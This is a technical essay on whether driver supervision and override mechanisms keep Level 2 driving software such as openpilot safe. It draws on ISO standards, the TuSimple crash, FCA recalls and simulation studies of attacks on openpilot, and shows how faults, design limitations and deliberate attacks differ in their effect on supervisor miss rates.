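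ISO 11270 covers lane keeping assistance, which it assumes will help a driver who is already steering to stay in the lane, and not perform "automatic driving". ISO's planned revision also states that such a system does not provide sustained lateral control to reduce the work of steering. Because openpilot provides sustained steering, it uses limits that ISO chose for drivers with less reason to let go of the wheel. Compliance with ISO 11270 is therefore good evidence that a command will not be violent, but weak evidence that a hands-off supervisor will have time to correct it.

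### Limits tight enough for a slow reaction

A developer could choose a tighter limit to give a slow driver time to react to a wrong command, but that limit would also prevent ordinary steering. For the car to take at least 2.5 seconds to move 1 metre sideways, its sideways acceleration must stay below 2 ÷ 2.5², or 0.32 m/s². A car following a bend of radius *R* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*. At 30 metres per second, a limit of 0.32 m/s² therefore allows only bends with a radius of about 2,800 metres or more, while a limit of 3 m/s² allows bends with a radius as small as 300 metres.

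Limiting only the jerk does not avoid the problem. If acceleration builds up steadily from zero, the jerk must stay below about 0.38 m/s³ for the car to take at least 2.5 seconds to move 1 metre. At that limit, the car would need 7.8 seconds, or 234 metres of road, to build up the acceleration needed to follow a 300-metre bend.

A limiter could instead allow strong steering only where the road bends, but it would then need road data from a map or a camera. Worn paint or a forged image that causes an error in the driving software might also cause one in the limiter, so the limit would no longer work the same way for faults, design limitations and attacks.

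Tight limits are more practical for slow vehicles. At 10 metres per second, a limit of 0.32 m/s² still allows bends with a radius as small as about 310 metres. That might suit a shuttle on a gently curving private road, though it could not turn at an ordinary junction at that speed.

### When the software stops steering

All these calculations concern a command that is too strong. For a missing command, comma.ai claims in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that "doing nothing is always a safe option."

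If the software stops steering and the wheels straighten while the car is travelling at 30 metres per second round a bend of 300-metre radius, the car loses the sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² it needs to stay in its lane. It leaves its intended path as quickly as it would on a straight road if the software wrongly commanded 3 m/s², and is 1 metre off course after about 0.8 seconds. The limiter does not prevent this, because an acceleration of zero is within any limit.

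How much time the driver has depends on the bend. At 30 metres per second, the figures are:

| Radius of the bend | Sideways acceleration needed | Time to deviate 1 m after steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 3.0 m/s² | 0.8 s |
| 1,000 m | 0.9 m/s² | 1.5 s |
| 2,800 m | 0.32 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| 5,000 m | 0.18 m/s² | 3.3 s |

Doing nothing is therefore fairly safe for a few seconds on a nearly straight motorway. On a tighter bend, it is as dangerous as the strongest wrong command that ISO 11270 allows on a straight road. Slowing down helps in both cases, since halving the speed on the same bend doubles the time available. A developer can gain time by restricting where and how fast the car drives, but the restrictions must apply to the whole trip because they have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

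Engineers who analyse steering systems generally treat loss of steering as a serious hazard. In *Safety Design Strategies in Highly Autonomous Drive Level 2*, Stolfa, Stolfa and colleagues (2021) rate it ASIL D at high speed on a country road, the same as too much steering. Conventional designs treat switching off the steering motor as a safe state, but Stolfa and colleagues point out that this relies on a driver who is ready to steer. For Level 2, they want the car to keep steering for up to four seconds until the driver takes over. They propose using the stability control system as the backup because it is already in the car and would cost less than duplicate steering hardware.

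Such a backup would help if a fault disabled the steering motor or its computer, but not if the software failed to detect the bend, because the backup would follow the same wrong path as the main system. The driver might see the same lack of steering in either case.

The source can also affect how suddenly the steering disappears. ISO 11270 requires assistance to fade out smoothly when the system enters standby, for instance because it can no longer find the lane markings. If the steering in the 300-metre bend faded evenly over two seconds, the car would deviate by 1 metre after about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8. But the system can respond this way only if it recognises that it has lost the markings, and a sudden loss of power might not allow a fade-out.

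The warning may differ too. ISO 11270 requires the car to inform the driver if a failure makes the system unavailable, but its definition of failure excludes temporary problems such as bad lane markings. When the markings are bad, the driver may get only a change in the status display. The same action could therefore stop suddenly with a warning if the cause is a fault, or gradually with hardly any sign if the cause is worn paint. An analyst who uses one miss rate for both would have to show that these differences don't matter.

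### When the software does not brake

Suppose the car follows another at 30 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres. The car in front brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If the software does nothing and the driver can also brake at 7 m/s², the driver has exactly 1.5 seconds to start braking. When both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the time available equals the time gap between them.

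If the software does respond immediately, but within the limits of ISO 15622, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 3.5 m/s², and the driver has about 2.5 seconds to start braking fully. Without the software's braking, the driver would have a second less in this example. A longer following distance could restore that second if the software is already tracking the car in front, but no limit on the software's commands could.

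This example also shows that a limit meant to prevent excessive braking for a false obstacle can leave the car braking too weakly for a real one. The software may correctly decide to brake, but the driver has to supply the rest of the braking. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) describes how response delays and restricted deceleration can leave very little space when the car in front slows abruptly, and reports that such situations were occasionally recorded on the road.

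Drivers have even less protection against a stationary obstacle. ISO 15622 does not require adaptive cruise control to respond to stationary or slow-moving objects, so a car that does not brake for a parked lorry can still comply with the standard. In the Volvo experiments, the cars were travelling at about 20 metres per second when the object reappeared 60 metres ahead. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres, so a driver who chose to brake had roughly 1.6 seconds to begin, including any time spent waiting for the software.

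### The driver who already expects to act

comma.ai could reply that an attentive driver is already prepared to steer and brake. Its advice tells users never to rely on the car to take or maintain an action. They should rely on it only to avoid things such as jerking the wheel, or continuing to act after they have pressed the brake. Read this way, "doing nothing" is safe because steering round the bend was always the driver's job, and the software was only helping.

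The reply works for a driver who is steering along with the system, because they are already turning the wheel into the bend and need to push only a little harder if the assistance disappears. Even a driver who only rests their hands on the wheel and responds in 0.7 seconds has a reasonable chance of reacting in time on a 1,000-metre bend, where the car takes 1.5 seconds to deviate by 1 metre. The reply also works for braking if the driver, knowing that the system never responds to stationary vehicles, brakes for each one without waiting.

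It works much less well for a hands-off driver whose car has steered correctly through every bend for months. If that driver takes the Level 2 average of 2.14 seconds to start responding, the car will already be at least 1 metre off course on any bend with a radius below about 2,000 metres. A slower driver would need a gentler bend to respond in time. Becker and colleagues concluded that the usual assumption that a Level 2 driver can resume steering at once "may not always be correct", so they analysed systems that ensure the driver stays engaged separately from systems that do not.

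A safety case that relies on this reply needs evidence that supervisors drive this way. The developer could silently switch off the steering in a bend on a test track and measure how far the car drifts out of its lane, both with the driver's hands on the wheel and with them off. The result could cover both a failed steering computer and software that misses the bend, provided the steering stops in the same way, the driver gets the same warning and the wheel still turns freely.

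## Whether the override still works when something has gone wrong

If a power failure stops the steering motor in a bend, the car leaves its lane. The driver can still turn the wheel, but it is suddenly much heavier, so the same failure also makes the correction harder. The fifth premise of the argument, that the supervisor's action takes control away from the software, therefore needs an independence condition: whatever causes the unsafe output must not also disable or delay the override, or hide whether it has worked. For example, a fault could make the display show that the driver has control while the software is still steering.

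Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that defeats two things at once, such as a control system and its backup. Ordinary tests of the override can miss it. Suppose engineers press the brake pedal 10,000 times in cars that are working normally, and the software fails to let go once. The override then fails on 0.01% of occasions. But if 2% of the unsafe outputs from faults come from a fault that also blocks the override, its failure rate when a fault has occurred is:

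*c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 2%

Here *c* is the share of unsafe outputs with a common cause, and *q* is the failure rate in normal cars. The result is 200 times what the engineers measured, and driver training cannot bring the miss rate for faults below this result.

### From the pedal to the brakes

An override has to stop the software's commands and let the driver's own steering or braking reach the wheels. In most cars, these two functions use different paths. The table shows a typical arrangement.

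| Control | Direct path | Electronic path | What the driving computer may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | A column to the front wheels | Force sensor and assistance motor | The motor, its computer and their power supply |
| Brake pedal | Hydraulic pressure | A switch that cancels the software | The brake computer and the network |
| Accelerator pedal | Usually none | Pedal sensor | The controller of the engine or motor |
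| Cancel button | None | The whole path | The network and the power supply |

Some newer cars replace even the direct paths with electronics. In steer-by-wire cars, no column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. In many electronic braking systems, a computer normally sets the brake pressure based on a signal from the pedal, with a hydraulic connection only as a fallback.

A recall in May 2018 shows that a fault can prevent the driver from cancelling cruise control without disabling the brakes. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) recalled about 4.8 million vehicles because a short circuit while cruise control was accelerating could leave the driver unable to cancel it, according to Automotive Fleet's *FCA Recalls 4.8M Vehicles for Cruise Control* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that switching off cruise control or tapping the brake would not cancel it, but the driver could still stop the vehicle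 with the brakes or shift into neutral. NHTSA was slightly more cautious and told owners that they "may be able to" stop by pressing the brake pedal.

These were ordinary cruise controls, and the driver was steering throughout. But the recall suggests that a developer should test the two functions separately. If a test driver stamps on the brake and the car stops, the test passes even if the cancel signal has failed. The failure may show only when the driver lifts their foot and the car accelerates again.

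### Design limitations usually leave the override intact

When worn lane markings mislead the lane-finding software, the brake pedal, steering column and network still work normally. The software sends a wrong command, but the driver can cancel it as easily as usual. For most design limitations in perception, a developer can therefore use override tests from normal cars and expect a failure rate close to *q*.

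The override can be less effective when the condition that triggers a design limitation also affects the driver or the road. Low sun may dazzle the driver and wash out the camera's image. Snow may hide the lane markings and make the road slippery. If snow reduces the available deceleration from 7 to 2 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 225 metres to stop instead of 64. Pressing the brake pedal still cancels the software, but the driver may brake too late.

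The override can also have design limitations. Some systems treat a certain force on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver wants control. A driver may have to struggle with the wheel before the software disengages if the threshold is too high, while a knee against the wheel can accidentally switch off the automated steering if it is too low. A driver who does not notice this believes that the software is still steering, and in a bend the car will run wide. A clear sound at every disengagement helps, provided it works when the system switches off unexpectedly.

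Some vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, Strauß, Pinke and colleagues describe a test shuttle at Continental in which the safety operator's override was an emergency button. They point out that a standing operator may be unable to reach the button if the shuttle brakes, accelerates or turns violently. The unsafe motion itself could therefore keep the operator from overriding it, whether the cause was a fault, a design limitation or an attack.

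### Faults that reach both

Strauß and colleagues list four ways any element of a shuttle can fail: it can lose power, lose communication, break internally or receive a wrong command. The first two are the most obvious ways for a single fault to disable several elements, because many elements can share one battery or network. If the driving computer and the circuit that reads the stop button share a power supply, a drop in voltage could corrupt the computer's commands and make the button useless. For this reason, Strauß and colleagues' shuttle had two 12-volt batteries, an approach they call brute-force but sufficient for a prototype.

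In a prototype, the connection between the driving computer and the car's steering and brakes is another possible common cause of failure, because a defect in it can affect the driver's commands as well as the software's. Developers add this connection when they turn a production car into a test vehicle. The original manufacturer tested the brake pedal and power steering without it, so those test results may no longer hold. Under SAE's J3018 guidance, engineers should check for this kind of interference.

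The developer may also have incomplete information about the original vehicle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) describes a method, developed with the truck maker Scania, for extracting information from existing components and designing around what remains uncertain. Mohan notes that manufacturers usually rely on the driver to handle failures that nobody anticipated. An undocumented dependency between a new computer and an old brake circuit could cause such a failure and also affect the brakes the driver would need to handle it.

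Even if the mechanical connection is intact, the driver may not be strong enough to override the steering. A power steering motor can overpower a person, so manufacturers limit the force that driver-assistance systems can request, usually with a lower limit at higher speed. UN Regulation 79 also requires that a driver be able to override lane-keeping assistance with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, which most adults can manage with one hand.

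This override force limit applies to a system that is working as designed. If the steering computer fails, or a developer has bypassed the manufacturer's assistance commands to get sharper turns, the motor may pull much harder. Besides citing the 50-newton limit, a safety case therefore has to show what prevents the motor from exceeding it in the modified vehicle, including when the part that enforces the limit has failed.

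Delay is a weaker form of the same problem. A prepared driver needs 0.7 seconds to start steering. If a slow network adds 0.3 seconds, a wrong command of 3 m/s² moves the car 1.5 metres sideways, twice as far as without the delay.

### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, a test truck from TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and struck a concrete barrier. The truck was travelling at 65 mph, according to official crash data reported by Land Line, an American trucking magazine. A safety driver and a test engineer were on board, but nobody was hurt.

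In its report to NHTSA, which Koopman reproduces in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), TuSimple described the crash as a failed attempt to engage the system, caused by human error. The driver and engineer had tried to switch on automated driving when a computer unit had not been initialised. The vehicle control unit then turned the steering to the left. The safety driver took control and steered, but the left front tyre and the bodywork behind it had already touched the barrier.

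The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) cites an internal company report that when the crew engaged the system, it carried out a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which it should have erased. If the truck had been travelling at 65 mph since then, the command was meant for a place more than four kilometres back.

Neither TuSimple's report nor the Journal gives the driver's reaction time in seconds. Land Line's description of the video has the truck jerking left immediately after a test driver reached over to activate the system. The Drive describes the driver frantically turning the wheel to the right as the truck nearly clipped a pickup. Koopman judged that the driver reacted as quickly as one could realistically hope and that only luck kept the truck from hitting another vehicle.

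The crash shows that an alert, trained driver may not have enough time. It is less clear whether the override also failed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that TuSimple's safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel did not always switch off the system, and that management had dismissed their concerns. TuSimple replied that it actively reviews the risks that employees report. Koopman wonders whether this problem contributed to the crash, but notes that nobody had independently investigated it. The driver eventually regained control, which would fit either an override that worked but came too late or one that responded slowly.

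The timing may have been a common cause, since a fault that takes effect at engagement does so just when the crew are less ready to steer. Whoever reaches for the switch may have only one hand on the wheel, and the crew expect the truck to start moving the wheel by itself. Tests in which the failure comes after several minutes of automated driving would not show this.

TuSimple also told NHTSA that the crash did not meet the criteria for reporting, because the automated driving system had not been operating during the 30 seconds before contact. Even if that is correct under the reporting rules, a safety case can't treat a system as harmless just because its status is "off". The steering could still act on a command, so the override has to cut the command path to the steering and keep it cut until the system is ready.

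Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They said the driver should not have been able to engage a system that was not working properly, and the truck should have ignored commands even a few hundredths of a second old and never allowed such a sharp turn at that speed. None of these safeguards depends on the driver's reactions.

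TuSimple said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) that it had grounded its fleet, commissioned an independent review and added automated checks before engagement. It also said that this was the first road incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing. That figure is weak evidence about the override, because most of those miles did not test it against a fault of this kind. TuSimple (2023) later announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks, had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one, but the absence of a penalty does not establish that the design was sound.

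### An intruder on the same network

An attacker with access to the network that carries the driving commands may also be able to interfere with the signals that should cancel them. They could affect both the software's output and the override on purpose, at a time they choose, rather than by coincidence.

The best-known evidence that remote access can affect a vehicle's controls comes from 2015 research on a Jeep, made by FCA. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing summary of its inquiry, states that researchers remotely affected the vehicle's service brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. FCA recalled about 1.4 million vehicles with the same kind of radio.

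NHTSA does not rate how well a driver could have resisted these effects, so the finding does not show that an attacker could have defeated every override. The agency also found no confirmed case of hacking among the 30 complaints and field reports it reviewed. Twenty-six of these arrived after a magazine described the research, and most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning. The case is evidence of what an attacker could reach, but it provides almost no evidence of how often anyone would try.

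In the 2018 cruise control recall, drivers were told to press the brake if cruise control would not cancel. But the intruders in the 2015 research could affect the brakes, among other functions. Some Dodge Durangos from 2014 and 2015 could fall under both recalls. Pressing the brake was a reasonable response to the electrical fault, but an engineer could not assume that it would also work against an attack. Testing the pedal with a shorted circuit would not have shown whether it would work during an attack.

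FCA and NHTSA disagreed about what kind of problem this was. FCA's committee decided that the vulnerability was not a defect (FCA US, 2015), although NHTSA had asked the company to conduct a safety recall. A company that looks for override failures only in its list of defects could miss one that occurs only when someone attacks the vehicle.

### What can support the condition

The most direct support for the override is a small gate between the driving software and the actuators, separate from both the software and its computer. Openpilot's panda is one example. In Strauß and colleagues' shuttle, a control unit checked the main computer's commands and, if it found an error, replaced them with a command to brake and steer straight. If the control unit's own commands were corrupt, the steering became inactive and the brake system built up pressure by itself. The operator's commands overruled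 all others.

The shuttle's emergency buttons show how a design can make faults detectable. Two control units read each button, whose circuit normally carried 8 volts, and the shuttle stopped if the voltage fell below 5 or rose above 11. A broken wire would presumably bring the voltage close to zero, and a short circuit to the 12-volt supply would push it above 11, so either fault would stop the shuttle at once. With a simpler circuit, the operator might not have discovered that a button was dead until pressing it in an emergency.

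Strauß and colleagues did not rely on the operator to handle the most dangerous steering failure. They assumed a sideways acceleration of 6.5 m/s², which would take the shuttle 1.5 metres off its path in 0.7 seconds, faster than an operator could react. The shuttle compared its actual steering angle with the requested one, limited how quickly the angle could change, and stopped automatically if either check failed. An immediate emergency stop would not have prevented a crash once the shuttle was steering itself at that rate, so limiting the rate mattered as well as detecting the failure.

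A backup may also have to be stronger than the system it replaces. The shuttle's main brakes slowed it by up to 3.5 m/s² in normal driving, but Strauß and colleagues wanted at least 5 m/s² from the fallback because the shuttle keeps moving while it detects the failure. From 30 km/h, the stronger braking shortens the stopping distance from 9.9 to 6.9 metres, which offsets the distance the shuttle travels in about a third of a second of detection time.

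Developers can test all this through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and observing what happens. For the override of the drifting car, useful tests on a closed track would include:

- cutting the power to the driving computer while it steers through a bend
- freezing its last command, then switching the system off and on again
- holding the steering command at its limit while the driver pulls the other way
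- disconnecting the switch on the brake pedal

In each test, engineers would measure the force the driver needs and how long the software's command keeps acting. The second test might have exposed TuSimple's problem before the truck reached a highway.

The number of tests limits how low a failure rate the developer can demonstrate. If the override works in all 300 tests of one kind of fault, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time against that fault. Showing a rate below 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The result also covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject. Repeated tests are even weaker evidence against attacks, because an attacker looks for a case that the tests left out, so security specialists have to examine the override and try to defeat it.

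Checks before each drive can catch an override that has stopped working unnoticed because nobody was using it. Strauß and colleagues call this a sleeping failure and counter it with regular self-tests. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ and engineers check the override every *T* hours of driving, it is out of order for about λ*T*/2 of the driving time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that is 0.04% with a check before every eight-hour shift, and 2.5% if the only check is at an annual service after 500 hours.

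A morning check can't detect a control unit that restarts in the afternoon, so the system should also check itself each time it is engaged. Koopman asks whether TuSimple's crew had a two-person checklist to complete before engaging the system, and adds that people never follow procedures perfectly. It is therefore better for the vehicle to enforce the check than to leave it to the crew.

The gate also needs protection against unauthorised changes. It can refuse to install software without the developer's valid digital signature. A signed release can still contain a mistake, so the developer has to repeat the fault injection after every change to the gate.

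Repairs can be slow to reach customers' cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), FCA had remedied 38% of the recalled vehicles when it reported in October 2015, and 80% by July 2016. FCA's network provider had blocked long-range access much earlier, which shows the value of a measure that doesn't depend on owners. The operator of a test fleet can keep its vehicles off the road until they all have the new software.

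### The gate and the override need all three analyses

A developer who uses these measures can worry less about why the driving software sends a wrong command. But the gate and the override must then handle every wrong command, including those whose causes nobody has identified. The argument includes no further protection if they fail.

Under ISO 26262, a drift beside other traffic is rated ASIL B instead of ASIL D if it is simply controllable by the driver, which requires a working override. An analyst can't assume a working override when rating a failure of the override itself. The driver may then have no means of control, so that failure is rated ASIL D. The driving software can meet lower requirements only if the parts that let the driver take over meet stricter ones.

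ASIL D covers only faults, so the developer also has to look for design limitations in the gate, such as a limit that is too loose, a missing check on the age of commands or a button beyond the operator's reach. An ISO 21448 analysis may reveal these even if every component works. A cybersecurity analysis has to cover attempts to alter the gate, imitate its inputs or bypass it through another connection. An attack path to the gate deserves attention even if it seems difficult to carry out, because it could remove the protection against everything else.

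This is a lot of work, but it is feasible if the gate stays small enough for an engineer to read all its code and trace every wire from a stop button. It becomes harder as developers add features, such as a steering limit that depends on a map or camera.

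## Why a deliberate attack breaks the statistics

If the gate and the override both work and no intruder can reach either, an attack can only make the driving software send commands that a fault or a design limitation might also produce. In the same traffic, the supervisor can correct such a command as easily as if it were accidental. But the harm-rate sum multiplies how often each source produces an unsafe output, *r*, by the share that the supervisor misses, *m*, and an attacker can influence both.

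### Choosing the moment

A miss rate is an average over easy and hard moments. Suppose a supervisor misses 2% of drifts in ordinary traffic but 60% when a van is alongside in a wet bend, and such moments make up 1% of driving time. A camera fails without regard to the traffic, so about 1% of the drifts from failed cameras happen in hard moments:

*m* = 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 2.6%

If an attacker always waits for a hard moment, the miss rate is 60%, which is 23 times the rate for failed cameras with the same car, drift and supervisor. Even if the attacker times only one drift in ten to a hard moment, the miss rate is 7.8%, three times the failed-camera rate.

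Faults and design limitations can also cluster in hard moments. TuSimple's truck turned just as its crew engaged the system, and low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera together. A developer should therefore measure how often these faults and limitations occur in hard moments. The pattern usually lasts long enough to measure, but an attacker can change tactics once the developer has made one kind of moment safer.

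This also makes it risky to reuse a controllability class from ISO 26262. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the class definitions assume an attentive driver. An attacker may be able to wait until the driver is inattentive.

### One weakness in many cars

Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an unsafe output from a random hardware failure. On average, this happens to one car a year. The chance that it happens to ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million.

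Now suppose the cars share a security weakness, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody exploits it in all of them at once. The average is still one car a year, so *r* and the harm-rate sum stay the same. But in almost every year nothing happens, and when an attack succeeds, all 10,000 cars become dangerous together. A regulator could reasonably accept the first risk but not this one.

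The miss rate may also rise. When one car drifts, the van's driver can often make room, but this is harder if the van runs the same software and is drifting too.

A single security weakness can affect millions of vehicles. Parker, Zhang and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, cite research that found one in the keyless entry of almost 100 million Volkswagen vehicles built between 1995 and 2016. It affected the locks and not the steering, so the figure is evidence only of how widespread a weakness can be.

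Cars of the same model also share software defects and design limitations, but they usually encounter the triggers, such as worn lane markings or an unusual sequence of inputs, on different days. A snowstorm or a faulty update could still affect many cars at once, so developers have to consider shared causes even without an attacker. An attacker can deliberately trigger failures in many cars at the same time.

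### No stable rate of attack

*The Notion of Security Risk* considers a system with a bad state that inevitably leads to harm. How often the system enters this state in ordinary use gives the probability of harm. But someone who knows how to provoke the state can make it happen far more often.

If a fleet drives a million hours without a certain hardware failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three per million hours, provided the rate is constant. A million hours without an attack does not support the same conclusion. The attack rate may have been zero because nobody knew of the weakness or had a reason to exploit it, and either could change suddenly.

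In the earlier invented example, attacks on the second version of the car cause 0.005 harmful events per 1,000 hours, and the other two sources together cause 0.06. If attacks became twelve times as frequent, they would cause as many harmful events as the other two sources combined, and the driving record could not rule out such an increase.

This is why ISO/SAE 21434 rates the feasibility of an attack instead of its frequency. A feasibility rating can't replace *r* in the sum because it isn't a rate per hour. But a developer can calculate how many attacks per 1,000 hours would make the total unacceptable, then ask security specialists whether the attack is difficult enough to keep the rate below that number.

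### What safeguards prevented in simulation

The most detailed evidence on how well a supervisor and other safeguards cope with attacks comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of openpilot. They connected version 0.9.7 to MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The simulated car, travelling at 50 mph, approached a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 metres away. In four of the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed, accelerated, slowed down or stopped suddenly. In the other two, another car cut in or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lane.

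The researchers added errors directly to the output of the perception software, basing their sizes on earlier research on attacks. The errors changed the reported distance to the vehicle ahead, the reported curvature of the path the car should follow, or both. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 360 runs, or 120 for each type of error. A run counted as an accident if the car hit the vehicle ahead, left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside. With no safeguards switched on, every run ended in an accident.

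The safeguards included a simulated driver, limits on openpilot's commands modelled on those in the panda, and automatic emergency braking that used either the same corrupted data as openpilot or data from an independent source. Chen and colleagues also tested a neural network that replaced openpilot's commands when they looked wrong. The table shows the share of accidents each arrangement prevented, with a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

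| Safeguards switched on | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and output limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits, braking on corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits, braking on independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Braking on corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Braking on independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
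| Neural network | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by distance errors when it used independent data, but fewer than one in five when it used corrupted data. No arrangement prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by curvature errors. Emergency braking helped in these cases only because the car was also accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, so braking sometimes stopped it before it left the lane.

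The driver did better with both errors (69.2%) than with a curvature error alone (48.3%). This may be because the driver braked in 64% of the runs with both errors but in only 30% of those with a curvature error, and a slower car takes longer to leave its lane.

Adding other safeguards then made the results worse for both errors. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver did worst with output limits and no emergency braking. A developer can't assume that safeguards which help separately will also help together.

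### How much a faster driver helps

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with six reaction times and only the driver switched on:

| Reaction time | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 55.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 43.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

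For curvature errors, prevention fell from 77.5% to 40% as the driver's reaction time rose from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds. If an attacker could choose to strike only when the driver was that slow, the miss rate would rise from 22.5% to 60%. For distance errors, prevention stayed between 40% and 55%. With 120 runs per figure, chance could account for differences of several percentage points, so the small rises in the table don't show that slower drivers sometimes do better.

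The driver in these simulations followed fixed rules. It braked hard after the fixed delay, without changing the steering, in response to a collision warning, excessive speed, unexpected acceleration, a gap shorter than about one vehicle length or another car cutting in. If its own car came within half a metre of a lane line or triggered a lane departure warning, it steered back to the middle of the lane after the same delay.

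These rules may explain why reaction time mattered less for distance errors. A car travelling 20 mph faster than the vehicle ahead closes a 5-metre gap in about 0.6 seconds. If the short gap is the first thing the driver reacts to, even a one-second delay is too long.

The simulated driver never looked away, doubted a warning or waited to see whether the software would correct itself. The errors began when the car reached a certain position, whatever the driver was doing, so the study did not test what happens when an attacker chooses the moment. The rates therefore measure how hard these outputs are to correct, and would apply equally to a fault that caused the same errors.

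Even so, the study shows how much the timing of an error can matter. Together, the driver, the limits and emergency braking that relied on corrupted data prevented 47.3% of accidents from curvature errors on a dry road, but only 18.3% when friction was 75% lower, as on ice. For distance errors, the share fell only from 50.8% to 43.3%.

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier openpilot simulation in which a driver with a 2.5-second reaction delay prevented 83.3% of hazards from attacks on acceleration and none from attacks on steering.

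Real drivers' response delays vary. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite research in which the start of braking depended on how quickly the vehicle ahead appeared to grow. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, most using factory systems and some using openpilot. The danger often increased after the driver took over. Of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. A simulation that counts only the delay before the driver's first response can miss this. The data include no known attacks, so they can improve the driver model but can't provide a miss rate for attacks.

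### Attacks on human participants

Several experiments have exposed people to simulated attacks. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) put 20 drivers through four attacks each in a simulated Level 2 car, without telling them the study was about security. The drivers noticed something unusual in 72 of the 80 cases (90%), but in 40 of the 80 (50%) they noticed it and did not stop.

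The 50% figure is not a miss rate. In one of the four attacks, the instrument panel kept going dark while the car drove on normally. Nineteen drivers noticed and none stopped, but continuing to drive was not obviously dangerous. In the other three attacks, which affected the driver's view, a stop sign or the traffic lights, drivers stopped in 37 of 60 cases (62%). The awareness questions were multiple choice, so the answer options may have helped some drivers recognise what they had seen.

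Preparation seems to help drivers respond to an attack. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* reports a road experiment in which 50 people drove a medium heavy-duty vehicle while its instruments were attacked. Drivers who didn't know an attack was possible took an average of 30.29 seconds to react. Those who knew that one might happen took 16.12 seconds, and those who also had basic instructions for responding took 7.53 seconds. Everyone in the last group stopped. A company could easily brief its safety drivers this way, but even 7.53 seconds would be far too long for a sudden turn. The experiment measured how long drivers took to decide that strange instruments were a reason to stop, which is a different task from correcting a swerve.

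In Parker and colleagues' simulator study of 32 young drivers, about ten minutes of training made drivers much more likely to pull over. Drivers who received only warnings looked at them but did not necessarily act. In the newest study, Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, some drivers received training and others a placebo programme. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the simulated car more steadily.

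An attack can also be easier for drivers to handle than a fault. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) exposed 38 people in a conditionally automated car to a ransomware attack shown on the screen and to a screen failure that gave no warning. Drivers took over more often after the ransomware attack. The visible sign probably mattered more than the cause, and an attacker who wants to cause a crash is unlikely to give drivers such a sign.

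None of these experiments measured how often supervisors miss a rare steering attack or compared an attack with an accident that produced the same output. The value of *m* for attacks is therefore still largely unknown.

### When the sources become interchangeable again

Output limits bind an attacker only if the attacker cannot alter or bypass them, and even then they just give every source the same maximum. A fault will seldom produce the strongest permitted command at the worst moment, while an attacker can aim for both. In Chen and colleagues' runs, adding limits to driver supervision changed the prevention rate from 40% to 45% for distance errors and from 48.3% to 45.8% for curvature errors. If limits are tight enough for a slow supervisor to respond in time even at the hardest moment, and the car can cope with a missing command, the miss rate is close to zero for every source and the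 sources become interchangeable. This may be feasible for a slow shuttle on gentle bends, but hardly for a car on a motorway.

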